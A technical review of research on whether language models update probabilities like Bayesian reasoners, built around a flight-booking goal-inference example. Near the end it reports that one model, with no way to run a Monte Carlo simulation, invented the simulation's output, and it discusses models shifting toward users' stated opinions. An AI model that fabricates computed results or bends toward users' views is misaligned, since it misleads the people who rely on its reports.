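| Qwen 2.5, 14.8 billion parameters | 0.743 | 0.482 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3, 8.0 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 | 0.84 |
| Falcon 3, 10.3 billion | 0.688 | 0.352 | 0.74 |
| Pythia, 12.0 billion | 0.681 | 0.396 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 0.595 | 0.329 | 0.93 |

The true slope should lie between the values in the last two columns if the errors in the likelihoods are unrelated to those in the other probabilities. These models therefore seem to under-update, but perhaps by much less than the fitted slopes imply. The slopes were lowest for the least probable evidence. Measurement error may explain part of this pattern too, because long sentences tend to be improbable and contain many words whose probabilities can differ for reasons of style.

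A more basic problem with token probabilities is that they depend on the order of the sentences. The prior times the likelihood is the probability of a text in which the speaker names an author and then describes a taste, but the posterior comes from a text in which the description comes first. Bayes' rule connects the two only if both orders are equally probable, and people may prefer one order. A perfect predictor of text could therefore fail the test without being wrong about authors.

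The slope shows how much an assistant's design affects its posterior. Suppose a user's sentence has a likelihood ratio of 81 and the prior is even. A program that multiplies the model's probabilities would get 0.988, while a model with a slope of 0.482 that gives its posterior directly would typically give about 0.89. The consistency test can't show which is closer to the truth.

### The information processing gap

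The economist and statistician Arnold Zellner (1988) gave a separate justification for the KL divergence. He treated inference as a process that takes in information from a prior and a likelihood and puts out a posterior. A good process should lose none of that information. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) sets out the argument step by step.

Zellner measured the information in each probability by its negative logarithm, averaged over the goals and weighted by the stated posterior $q$. The inputs are the prior and the likelihood, and the outputs are the stated posterior and the overall probability of the evidence, $P(e)$, which is 0.5 in the flight example. The four amounts for the model that answers 0.60 are as follows.

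| | Formula | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Input: prior | $-\sum_g q(g)\ln P(g)$ | 0.693 |
| Input: likelihood | $-\sum_g q(g)\ln P(e\mid g)$ | 0.727 |
| Output: stated posterior | $-\sum_g q(g)\ln q(g)$ | 0.673 |
| Output: evidence | $-\ln P(e)$ | 0.693 |

The inputs add up to 1.420 and the outputs to 1.366, so the process loses 0.054 nats. This equals the KL divergence calculated above, and the reason is that the four terms combine into

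$$\sum_g q(g)\ln\frac{q(g)\,P(e)}{P(g)\,P(e\mid g)}$$

Since $P(g)P(e\mid g)/P(e)$ is the posterior from Bayes' rule, the sum is the divergence between the stated posterior and the Bayesian one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two posteriors are equal. Multiplying all the likelihoods by the same constant doesn't change the Bayesian posterior or the divergence, so the measure also works with GOOD's scores.

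If the traveller does want to save money, an answer of 0.90 is closer to the truth than 0.75, yet it loses 0.072 nats of information, more than the answer of 0.60 does. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif point out that the loss measures agreement with the prior and likelihood, whereas people would usually call a posterior more informative if it were more concentrated around the truth. They add that Bayes' rule is uniquely optimal here because of how Zellner chose to measure information.

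In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to language models and called it the *information processing gap*. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method compares a model's posterior over four fixed hypotheses with the product of the model's own priors and likelihoods. Chen and colleagues tested several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic and often gave better results on the task.

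Whether a model is consistent therefore depends partly on how it receives the evidence. A developer who measures the gap with one procedure and builds the assistant with another learns little about the assistant. Chen and colleagues also propose using the gap to diagnose problems in larger systems that draw inferences with language models. In the flight example, if the gap were small for bookings and large for spoken requests, the developer would have reason to examine how the system handles requests.

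The gap penalises false certainty only lightly. If the model answers 100% after one cheap booking, the gap is only 0.29 nats, although that answer rules out the other goal permanently. Filbry and colleagues use the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is infinite when a model rules out something that Bayes' rule leaves possible. They keep it finite by raising stated zeros to one in a million, which gives the answer of 100% a score of about 2.9 nats. An assistant that acts on its conclusions needs to be evaluated with this stricter measure.

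### Belief that drifts predictably

Bayes' rule also constrains what a model should expect of its own future probabilities. Before the evidence arrives, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each piece of evidence is, must equal the prior:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(g\mid e) = P(g)$$

This is the *martingale property*. Suppose an assistant gives "save money" a probability of 0.5 and is about to ask whether the traveller would accept a stopover. It considers "yes" and "no" equally likely, and would move to 0.8 after "yes" and to 0.4 after "no". The average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the assistant can predict that asking will raise its probability by 0.1 on average.

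At least one of these numbers has to change. If the prior and the two answer probabilities are right, and the posterior after "yes" is 0.8, then the posterior after "no" must be 0.2. If the prior and both posteriors are right, the probability of "yes" must be 0.25. If the answer probabilities and both posteriors are right, the assistant's prior should be 0.6.

A bettor could exploit the drift with a Dutch book spread over time. The bettor pays 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the traveller wants to save money, and 0.20 for a side bet that returns 0.40 if the traveller answers "no", which is fair if both answers are equally likely. After "yes", the bettor sells the ticket for 0.80, gaining 0.30, and loses the 0.20 side bet. After "no", the bettor sells the ticket for 0.40, losing 0.10, and gains 0.20 on the side bet. The profit is 0.10 in both cases.

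A single answer can move the probability a long way without violating the property. The property also uses the probabilities that the model itself assigns to the answers. If real travellers say "yes" far more often than the model predicts, the model's probability for saving money will rise on average even if it is perfectly coherent.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on models that learn from examples in the prompt. They used *exchangeable* data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated coin flips. For such data, the property requires that

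$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$$

where $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are the observations so far and $k$ is any positive whole number. After 50 flips, for instance, a model must give heads the same probability on the 51st flip as on the 60th. To check this, Falck and colleagues let a model generate the flips in between, many times over, and averaged the results. If the average moves, the model has learned something from data that it made up, which they call an "introspective hallucination". Their practical example is a drug company that has results for half of its patients and lets a model fill in the rest.

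By de Finetti's theorem, under mild conditions, predictions for a sequence are exchangeable exactly when they match those of a Bayesian with a prior over some hidden quantity, such as the bias of a coin. Exchangeable predictions must have the martingale property, so a model that violates it is not Bayesian in this sense, though passing a test for this property doesn't prove that a model is Bayesian.

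Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often did not. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips instead of 25. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

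Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long sequence. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step would go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. The results are therefore strong evidence that these models, which are now old, don't make exact Bayesian predictions, but they don't show that a model's next prediction is far off.

Drift also appears in ordinary question answering. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers still in the context, and recorded the exact probability of each option every time. The probabilities drifted over the first few answers, although the models had received no new information, and later settled. The paper also fine-tunes models to reduce the drift. An assistant that writes "this traveller probably wants to save money"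 into its notes could have a similar problem, since it may later treat its own guess as evidence.

### What order-dependence costs

A Bayesian who regards a set of observations as exchangeable makes the same prediction whatever order they arrive in, but a language model's prediction often changes with the order. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but they argue that the size of the error matters more than whether there is one. They measure how much worse a model predicts the next observation than a Bayesian would.

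For an order $o$ of the same observations, let $q_o$ be the model's prediction, and let $\bar q$ be the average of its predictions over all orders. With $b$ for the Bayesian prediction, Chlon and colleagues prove that

$$\text{average over } o \text{ of } \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_o) = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J$$

where $J$ is never negative and is the extra cost of relying on a single order. Suppose the correct probability is 0.75 and a model gives 0.85 when it reads the evidence in one order and 0.65 when it reads it in the other. Its average is exactly right, so all of its average cost of about 0.029 nats comes from $J$. If it gave 0.75 and 0.55 instead, averaging would reduce the cost from 0.043 to 0.023 nats but still leave it at 0.65. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the average is close to Bayesian, so Chlon and colleagues had to test that separately.

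In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models predicted the next symbol in random sequences. After 256 symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model's single-order predictions had a log loss 0.020 bits higher than exact Bayesian prediction with two possible symbols, and 0.039 bits higher with four. The excess was about half as large for the 14-billion-parameter model. For scale, predicting 0.68 when the right probability is 0.75 adds about 0.02 bits of log loss.

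Goal inference usually involves far fewer than 256 observations. With four possible symbols, even the order-averaged predictions were 0.12 to 0.13 bits away from Bayesian ones after four observations, compared with about 0.005 bits after 256. With two symbols, the distance after four observations was 0.011 bits for the smaller model and 0.019 bits for the larger.

The same experiments help show whether a model does more than repeat observed proportions, a question that the chains of GPT-4 coin-flip predictions left open. With few observations, the Qwen models' predictions were much closer to Bayesian predictions than to the observed proportions. Much of this difference arises because proportions assign zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. A rule that adds one to every count matched the models' predictions about as well as the Bayesian predictions did, but that rule is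 itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior.

The loss in predictive score from sensitivity to order also varies with the task and the model. On 1,200 exam questions, averaging the smaller Qwen model's predictions over 16 orders of the worked examples improved its logarithmic score by only 0.0023 nats and barely changed its accuracy. When the prompt contained several documents as evidence for an answer, averaging over their order improved the score by 0.104 nats per token for the same model but only 0.010 for a Llama model of similar size.

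Chlon and colleagues traced the effect to *positional encoding*, the part of a language model that represents each token's position. Small models they trained without it gave the same predictions in every order. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each example reduced the variation between orders about 21-fold on random sequences. But on a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the model's average loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. Many tasks depend on order, so developers can't simply remove a model's sensitivity to it.

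### People who reveal preferences in an arbitrary order

Updating errors that have a small effect on average can still matter to a traveller whose evidence arrives in a particular order. Three cheap bookings and one fast one should give odds of 9:1, a probability of 0.9, regardless of their order. Suppose a model applies an update exponent of 1 to the latest booking and 0.5 to each earlier one. If the fast booking comes last, the odds are $3^{0.5}$, a probability of about 0.63. If it comes first, the odds are $3^{1.5}$, a probability of about 0.84. An assistant that books without asking when the probability exceeds 0.8 would question the first traveller and book for the second, although their choices differ only in order.

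Averaging over the four possible positions of the fast booking gives 0.79. This treats the two travellers alike, but the result is well below 0.9 because the model underweights the earlier bookings. This assistant would need both order-averaging and a correction to the update exponent, since they solve different problems.

The order of the evidence is often arbitrary. An assistant may ask about budget before departure times because its designer wrote the questions that way, and a shop may list purchases alphabetically. In such cases, the developer can score several shuffled versions of the list and average the probabilities. But if a traveller says "keep it cheap" and later adds "actually, my employer is paying", shuffling the two statements would lose the correction. The order also mattered for the cake shopper from the introduction, who narrowed one request over several turns.

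The order of past bookings sometimes matters, since a run of recent fast flights may mean that the traveller's priorities have changed. If the developer writes the date next to each booking, they can shuffle the list without hiding the original order from the model.

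## How much models learn from repeated choices

After a traveller books the cheap flight four times, the probability that they want to save money should be 0.988. A model with an update exponent of 0.5 reaches only 0.90, because it turns odds of 81:1 into 9:1, and a model with an exponent of 0.25 reaches 0.75. An assistant that books without asking when the probability passes 0.95 would need to see three cheap bookings if it updates correctly, six with an exponent of 0.5, and eleven with an exponent of 0.25.

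A model can also arrive at 0.75 by updating correctly on the first booking and ignoring the later ones. After four bookings, this gives the same probability as an exponent of 0.25. After twelve, a model with that exponent has reached odds of 27:1, or a probability of 0.96, while a model that learned only from the first booking is still at 0.75.

### The flight-recommendation task

*Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Google's Gemma 2 models learn a traveller's preferences from repeated choices. The models' accuracy stayed constant as they received more information. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) extended the test to eight models and to people.

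In the task, an assistant serves a simulated traveller for five rounds. Each round offers three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one, and the traveller then reveals which one they prefer. The experimenters tell the assistant that the traveller's preferences stay the same and that it has to work them out. After each round, the experimenters test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without revealing the answers. These tests run on separate branches of the conversation, so nothing from them carries over into later rounds.

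A traveller's goal consists of four weights, one per feature, each of which is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight on price means a preference for cheap flights and a positive one a preference for expensive flights. There are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and leaving out the traveller who is indifferent to everything gives 624. For a flight $o$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_4$, scaled from 0 to 1, a traveller with weights $w_1, \dots, w_4$ calculates the score

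$$r(o) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} w_j\, x_j$$

and picks the flight with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

Suppose three flights differ only in price and duration. Their prices are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and their durations are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. A traveller who weights price at −1 and duration at −0.5 scores them −0.55, −0.60 and −0.95, and picks the cheapest. A traveller who weights both at −1 scores them −1.0, −0.7 and −1.0, and picks the middle-priced one.

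The standard of comparison is a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts with a probability of 1/624 for each possible traveller. The likelihood of a choice is 1 for every traveller who would have made it and 0 for all others. In the example, seeing someone pick the cheapest flight permanently rules out the traveller who weighs price and duration equally. The program then averages the remaining travellers' weights and recommends the flight that scores highest under that average.

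This all-or-nothing likelihood is softmax choice with a very large $\beta$. An update exponent has no effect on it, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. A model that uses these likelihoods but gives them too little weight would therefore still match the Bayesian Assistant. A model that falls short must be allowing for mistakes in the traveller's choices, misjudging what the choices imply, or failing to act on what it has inferred. Allowing for mistakes is reasonable, since nothing in the instructions rules out inconsistent choices, but it would only slow learning.

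### Accuracy after one choice and after five

The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations. Choosing at random would give 33%.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 45 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 42 | 49 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 37 | 40 |
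| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36 | 38 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 37 | 37 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results may not hold for current ones. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), written by two of the researchers, summarizes the main finding as accuracy that often levels off after a single interaction. That describes the small models better than the larger ones. Llama 3.3 gained 13 points between the first and fifth rounds, more than half of the Bayesian Assistant's 23-point gain. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model gained more.

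The small models may not have learned much from the first choice either. van Steenkiste and Linzen mention that untrained models often act as if everyone wants the cheapest option. Always recommending the cheapest flight would score slightly above 33% here, so a score of 37% is weak evidence of learning. This strategy is always right for travellers who care only about low prices and always wrong for those who care only about high prices, so it averages 50% across these two groups. It scores about 33% among travellers who are indifferent to price.

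Other results also suggest that Gemma 2 relied on its prior. The 9-billion-parameter version did worse the further a traveller's preference weights were from that prior. When Qiu and colleagues counted only simulated travellers with preferences that real people had reported, its accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%. An assistant like this would look competent in a trial with typical customers but fail unusual ones, however much of their booking history it was given.

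To compare people with the models, Qiu and colleagues recruited 720 people to play the assistant for 48 of the simulated travellers, with 15 people for each. People gained 8 points over the five rounds, more than every model except Llama 3.3, but they too fell far short of the Bayesian Assistant. They tended to rely on simple rules when they had little evidence. In one example, the traveller strongly preferred early departures and did not care about price. The traveller picked a 6 a.m. flight for $370, but 60% of the people playing the assistant recommended a 10 p.m. flight for $280.

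After each round, these people also filled in a questionnaire about what they thought the traveller preferred. Their answers became steadily more accurate, although their recommendations did not improve in every round. People, like language models, can therefore show a gap between what they infer and what they recommend.

### Remedies that failed

Qiu and colleagues tried several ways of improving the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 without training it. Asking it to reason step by step and estimate probabilities for each preference raised its accuracy after the last round from 37% to 39%. Replacing descriptions such as "2 hr 30 min" with plain numbers gave 36%, so trouble reading the descriptions did not cause the low accuracy. The base model did about as well as the post-trained one, so post-training does not explain it either.

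Extending the conversation from five rounds to 30 left Gemma 2's accuracy at 37%. This is the most informative of the failures because it rules out slow learning, so the model had either stopped learning or never started. In the two-goal example, even an update exponent of 0.25 would turn 30 cheap bookings into odds of more than 3,000:1.

Fine-tuning was the only method Qiu and colleagues tried that clearly improved the recommendations. The failure of step-by-step prompting is weak evidence about newer models that reason at length before answering. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* reports that such reasoning greatly improves these models' inference from evidence.

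### Failing to infer and failing to use

A model can recommend the wrong flight because it estimated the traveller's preferences incorrectly, or because it chose the wrong flight given a correct estimate. To separate these causes, Qiu and colleagues asked the models about the traveller's preferences, for example "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for ..." For open models, they read the token probabilities of the five numbers. They then had a program choose a flight based on the answers, using the same method as the Bayesian Assistant. The table compares these choices with Gemma 2's own recommendations after the last round.

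| Condition | Gemma's own recommendation | Program using Gemma's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard task | 37% | 48% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39% | 46% |
| Numbers instead of descriptions | 36% | 39% |
| 30 rounds | 37% | 43% |
| Exact posterior in the conversation | 38% | 62% |

Multiplying the answers for the four features treats the preferences as independent. This assumption cannot change the program's recommendation, which uses only the average weight of each feature, because those averages don't depend on whether the preferences are related. Qiu and colleagues do worry that it gives an incomplete picture of the model's beliefs.

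The program scored 11 points more than Gemma 2 with the same answers, so Gemma had evidently inferred something that it did not use. In the original models, the two methods chose the same flight less than half the time. The failure to use information is clearest in the last row, where the conversation contained the Bayesian Assistant's own probabilities for each preference. Gemma had nothing left to infer, but its recommendations improved by only one point.

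The same row gives a rough breakdown of the gap between 37% and the Bayesian Assistant's 81%. About 11 points come from not using what the model had inferred. Another 14 come from not inferring the preferences, since supplying them raised the figure from 48% to 62%. The last 19 come from the readout, because the model's answers on the five-point scale don't reproduce the correct probabilities even when it has just read them. A developer who measured only the 48% would therefore attribute too much of the shortfall to inference.

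In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with film ratings. They tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. A model saw 50 ratings by an unknown user, one per turn, and had to judge which of four types the user belonged to and how they would rate another film. Neutral labels replaced the films' titles, so the model had to rely on the ratings. The prompt gave each type's average rating for every film, while the Bayesian reference used the full distribution of ratings, so the models could not be expected to match it exactly.

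The researchers measured distance from the reference as *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the distance for user types fell from 61.4 for the smallest Llama to 45.4 for the largest, while the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28.1 to 53.0. Across all seven models, the two distances had a correlation of about −0.87, so the models that inferred the user type best were generally furthest from the reference on the rating.

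This reversal is less serious than it looks, because total variation distance heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. A model that assigns 100% to three stars is at a distance of 60 percentage points, even though it predicts the average rating exactly. The average error of the models' predicted ratings generally fell or levelled off as the models saw more ratings.

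A second version of the question gives better evidence of a failure to use information. Some models predicted the rating better when the prompt named the type they had considered most probable, though the gains were modest and uneven. The models had already worked out what the prompt told them, so any gain came from using that information.

The same thing happened when users did not describe their situation plainly. In a medical task, a simulated patient described symptoms over several turns, either exaggerating them, playing them down, insisting on a self-diagnosis or reporting them accurately. By mid-conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80, yet their error in judging urgency stayed about the same. Naming the inferred style in the prompt reduced the error for several medium-sized and large models. An assistant may recognise that a traveller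 exaggerates and still take "I can't afford a penny more" literally.

### Coin flips and overshooting

Results from coin flips are more favourable. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* found that models broadly followed Bayesian updates as they saw more flips of a biased coin, and that the remaining error lay mainly in the prior. An error in the prior fades as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts as if it had already seen eight heads and two tails, and the coin lands heads a quarter of the time. Its estimate of the chance of heads should fall from 0.8 to about 0.43 after 20 flips and 0.30 after 100. An assistant that sees only five bookings doesn't have enough evidence to overcome a poor prior, so its estimates could stay wrong even if it updates perfectly.

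Samanta and colleagues also used coins, with true probabilities of heads of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their models usually moved in the right direction over 100 flips. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues call this over-updating, but giving the flips too much weight cannot produce it. With a uniform prior, $h$ heads in $n$ flips and an update exponent of $\lambda$, the probability of heads on the next flip is

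$$\frac{1 + \lambda h}{2 + \lambda n}$$

For 75 heads in 100 flips, this gives 0.740 with an exponent of 0.5, 0.745 with an exponent of 1 and 0.748 with an exponent of 2. The result never exceeds 0.75, however large the exponent, so overweighting the flips cannot explain an answer of 0.95. A model that gives that answer has turned a moderate probability into a nearly certain prediction.

The wording of the question may explain why the two studies disagree. Samanta and colleagues asked their post-trained models to predict the next flip, then measured the token probabilities of the two answers. As noted earlier, training that rewards correct answers favours always giving the likelier answer, here "heads". In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, models instead completed sentences that only report a toss and can end either way. This explanation would also fit the film ratings, but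 neither study tests it.

The formula also implies that the smaller models learned very little if they stayed near the middle. A model that answers 0.60 after 75 heads in 100 flips would have an update exponent of about 0.013. Coin flips are an easy test because any reasonable exponent gives nearly the same estimate after 100 flips. The exponent matters more with two goals that have fixed likelihoods, because it multiplies the log odds at every step. Good results with coins are therefore weak evidence that a model would handle four flight bookings correctly.

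### Updates that ignore the strength of the evidence

Some choices reveal more about a traveller's preferences than others. If two flights differ only in price, picking the cheaper one shows that the traveller prefers lower prices, while a choice between flights that differ in every feature is consistent with many preferences. Qiu and colleagues selected option sets by how much the traveller's choice would raise the probability the Bayesian Assistant assigned to the true preference weights. With highly informative sets, the Bayesian Assistant was almost always right after five rounds. The untrained Gemma 2's accuracy did not depend on how informative the sets were.

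A poker player's bets are also choices that reveal something hidden. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 probability judgements about an opponent's hand from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player games. They compared these with two calculated answers, one based only on which cards were possible and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's judgements were slightly closer to the answer that ignored the actions.

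The model also neglected base rates. It gave very weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%, which is less than a ninth of the correct odds. The equivalent error in goal inference would be to underestimate the probability of a common goal, such as wanting an ordinary flight at an ordinary price, and overestimate more distinctive ones.

The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their size barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). Ilanyan and Jain describe them as nearly fixed in size. A model that triples the odds after every piece of evidence over-updates when the correct likelihood ratio is 1.2, with an update exponent of about 6, and under-updates when the correct ratio is 27, with an exponent of 1/3. An average exponent of about 1 over many cases could hide both errors, so a developer should measure the exponent separately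 for weak and strong evidence.

The poker result comes from one model from 2024, and bets are harder to interpret than flight bookings because players bluff. But it agrees with the result of the flight task, where a different model was also insensitive to how much each choice revealed.

### Choices and assertions

Language models learn mostly from text in which people say what they think, so they might give too little weight to what a user chooses and too much to what the user asserts. *BASIL* tests part of this idea by asking six models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether other people would consider an action acceptable. One version of the prompt contained only neutral evidence. A second added that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and in a third the user said "I believe" it would. The named person serves as a control, because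 anyone's opinion can be legitimate evidence.

When the models wrote a single probability, the user's opinion shifted the log-odds by between 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for the smallest Llama model, compared with neutral evidence alone. This multiplied the odds by about 1.2 and 3.2, respectively. Most of the models shifted more for the user's opinion than for the named person's. The difference was only 7% to 8% of the odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, but it was large for the smallest Llama, where the named person's opinion had almost no effect. The user's opinion moved that model about as far as a cheap booking should move an assistant in the flight example.

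It is harder to establish whether these shifts are too large. *BASIL* compares each answer with the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods for the neutral evidence. That calculation gives the user's opinion no weight, so even a justified response to the opinion can count as an error. The paper reports that the opinion increased the error when a model had already over-updated. This is true by definition, because the comparison includes only cases where the opinion raised the answer, and raising an answer that is already too high makes it worse. When the model had under-updated, the opinion usually reduced the error, though it could have increased it by pushing the answer too far.

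The user's opinion was also a minor source of incoherence in these models. With neutral evidence alone, the typical gap between a model's answer and its own implied posterior was already 20 to 45 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion changed that gap by at most 6 points.

*BASIL*'s control does not work for statements about what the user wants. A user who says "I believe the negotiation will fail" may know no more about it than anyone else. But travellers who say "I want to save money" know far more about their own goals than a stranger does, so an assistant should update much more on their statement than on a stranger's claim about them. Treating that difference as flattery would make the assistant worse at inferring goals. The risk of flattery comes from users' opinions about facts that affect the recommendation, such as a traveller's mistaken belief that the later flight always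 arrives on time.

Taking part in a conversation can also bias the inference. Samanta and colleagues gave models 100 accounts of social conflicts, and Reddit users had judged whether each account's author was at fault. The models gave a lower probability that the author was at fault when they talked with a simulated author than when they read the same facts without responding. The difference was largest early on, and larger models reduced it as more facts emerged. Another language model had rewritten the author's messages for the conversations, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

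Other results count against a general tendency to overweight assertions. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, observed flips outweighed an explicit statement about the coin's bias. Gemma 2's recommendations hardly changed when the conversation included an explicit statement of the traveller's preferences. A fair comparison would require giving the same model a choice and a statement with equal likelihood ratios for the same goal, and no experiment here does this.

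### What decides the direction of the error

How directly the evidence bears on the answer seems to matter more than whether it is a choice or a statement. A coin flip is an example of what the model has to predict, so a model can do fairly well by continuing the pattern. To learn from a flight booking, the model has to compare the chosen flight with the two rejected ones on four features and work out which weights would produce that choice. Small models tend to under-update or stop learning when they have to do this extra work.

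Models are more likely to draw too strong a conclusion when they have to pick from a few possible answers. The larger models did this both when predicting coin flips and in the medical task. Even when patients reported their symptoms accurately, models rated between 54% and 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. The larger models also downgraded cases that needed observation to routine, so caution probably isn't the whole explanation. An assistant could make both kinds of error with the same traveller, learning too little about their preferences from their bookings and then being too sure of the flight it recommends.

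A developer can tell which failure an assistant has by asking it for the traveller's preferences and letting a program use them to choose the flight. If the program chooses better, the assistant has failed to use what it inferred, and the developer can leave the choice to the program. If the stated preferences are wrong, the program needs to do the inference as well, or the assistant needs to ask the traveller. Rescaling the updates helps only if the model's exponent is steady. Doubling every update on the log scale would correct a model with a constant exponent of 0.5. But if a model triples the odds whatever the evidence, doubling would make it multiply them by nine, even after a choice that should barely change them.

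## What longer reasoning and code execution change

Asking Gemma 2 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the flight task by only two points. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens in total, before they answer. Some can also write a program, run it and read the result. These abilities remove most of the errors models make when calculating a posterior from known likelihoods, but they help less reliably when a model has to estimate the likelihoods itself.

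### Calculating a posterior in writing

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer "0.90" at once, it must combine the prior with the likelihood of every booking within a few tokens. If it reasons in writing, each intermediate result becomes part of the text, and the model can use it in the next step. For three cheap bookings and one fast one, starting from even odds, the steps are

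$$\text{save money: } 0.5 \times 0.75^3 \times 0.25 \approx 0.0527 \qquad \text{save time: } 0.5 \times 0.25^3 \times 0.75 \approx 0.0059$$

The total is 0.0586, and dividing 0.0527 by it gives 0.90. A developer who reads these steps can tell whether an error came from the prior or the multiplication, although the text may omit some of what the model computed.

Filbry and colleagues give an example from Gemma 4 31B. The model received one measurement of an unknown protein, which only two of four candidates could plausibly have produced. Without reasoning, it gave the better candidate a probability of 0.643 instead of the correct 0.967, an update exponent of about 0.17. With reasoning, it wrote the formula for a bell curve, calculated each candidate's likelihood, divided by the total and got 0.967.

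### 20 Questions and ProteinWorld

The example comes from 20 Questions, one of two tasks that Filbry and colleagues used after their Dutch-book test to study updating over many pieces of evidence. The model tried to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions, with a different animal in each of 40 runs. After every answer, the model scored how well each animal on its candidate list fitted all the answers so far, and a program divided the scores by their total so that they summed to 1.

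The oracle, a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, used the model's own likelihoods because no outside source gives the probability that a given animal would get a "yes" to a given question. The model gave a probability for each answer separately, and the oracle multiplied them. Like the earlier tests, this one checks whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

ProteinWorld has a known posterior. Filbry and colleagues generated five fictional worlds with eight proteins each and made every protein the right answer once, for 40 runs again. The prompt stated the prior and all the probability distributions, and the model saw the results of up to six experiments. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute of the protein exactly, so a formula gives the likelihood. In the hard version, each result depends on several hidden attributes that influence one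 another, so the likelihood is an average over all their possible values. A computer can estimate this average by random sampling (Monte Carlo simulation).

In both tasks, a program used the model's current probabilities to pick the question or experiment that should reduce uncertainty most, so a bad posterior also led to less useful evidence. Filbry and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities diverged from those of an oracle that saw the same evidence. They also compared the model's final probability for the right answer with that of an oracle that picked its own experiments.

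Without reasoning, all five open models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 35B) diverged from the oracle after a few pieces of evidence. Their final probability for the right answer averaged at least 30 percentage points below the oracle's in both 20 Questions and the simple ProteinWorld. The weaker models identified almost none of the animals.

The two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 can also reason. When they did, their divergence in the simple ProteinWorld was close to zero regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the oracle's success throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and cases where the model ran out of tokens before finishing. The models also kept rechecking correct answers for thousands of tokens, which would use a lot of compute in an assistant that updates after every message.

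Reasoning reduced the divergence in 20 Questions too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions. This is weaker evidence for reasoning, because Filbry and colleagues also changed the readout, using token probabilities for models without reasoning and written numbers for those with it. The oracle also assumes that answers are independent once the animal is fixed. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 that a kiwi is nocturnal and 0.8 that it feeds after dark, the oracle multiplies them to get 0.64 for both. But the two facts go together, so 0.8 for both would be more sensible.

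In the hard ProteinWorld, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and named Monte Carlo simulation as the right method. It had no way to run a simulation, so it made up the output. The table shows its posteriors for one small example.

| Protein | Oracle | With code | Without code | Without code, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
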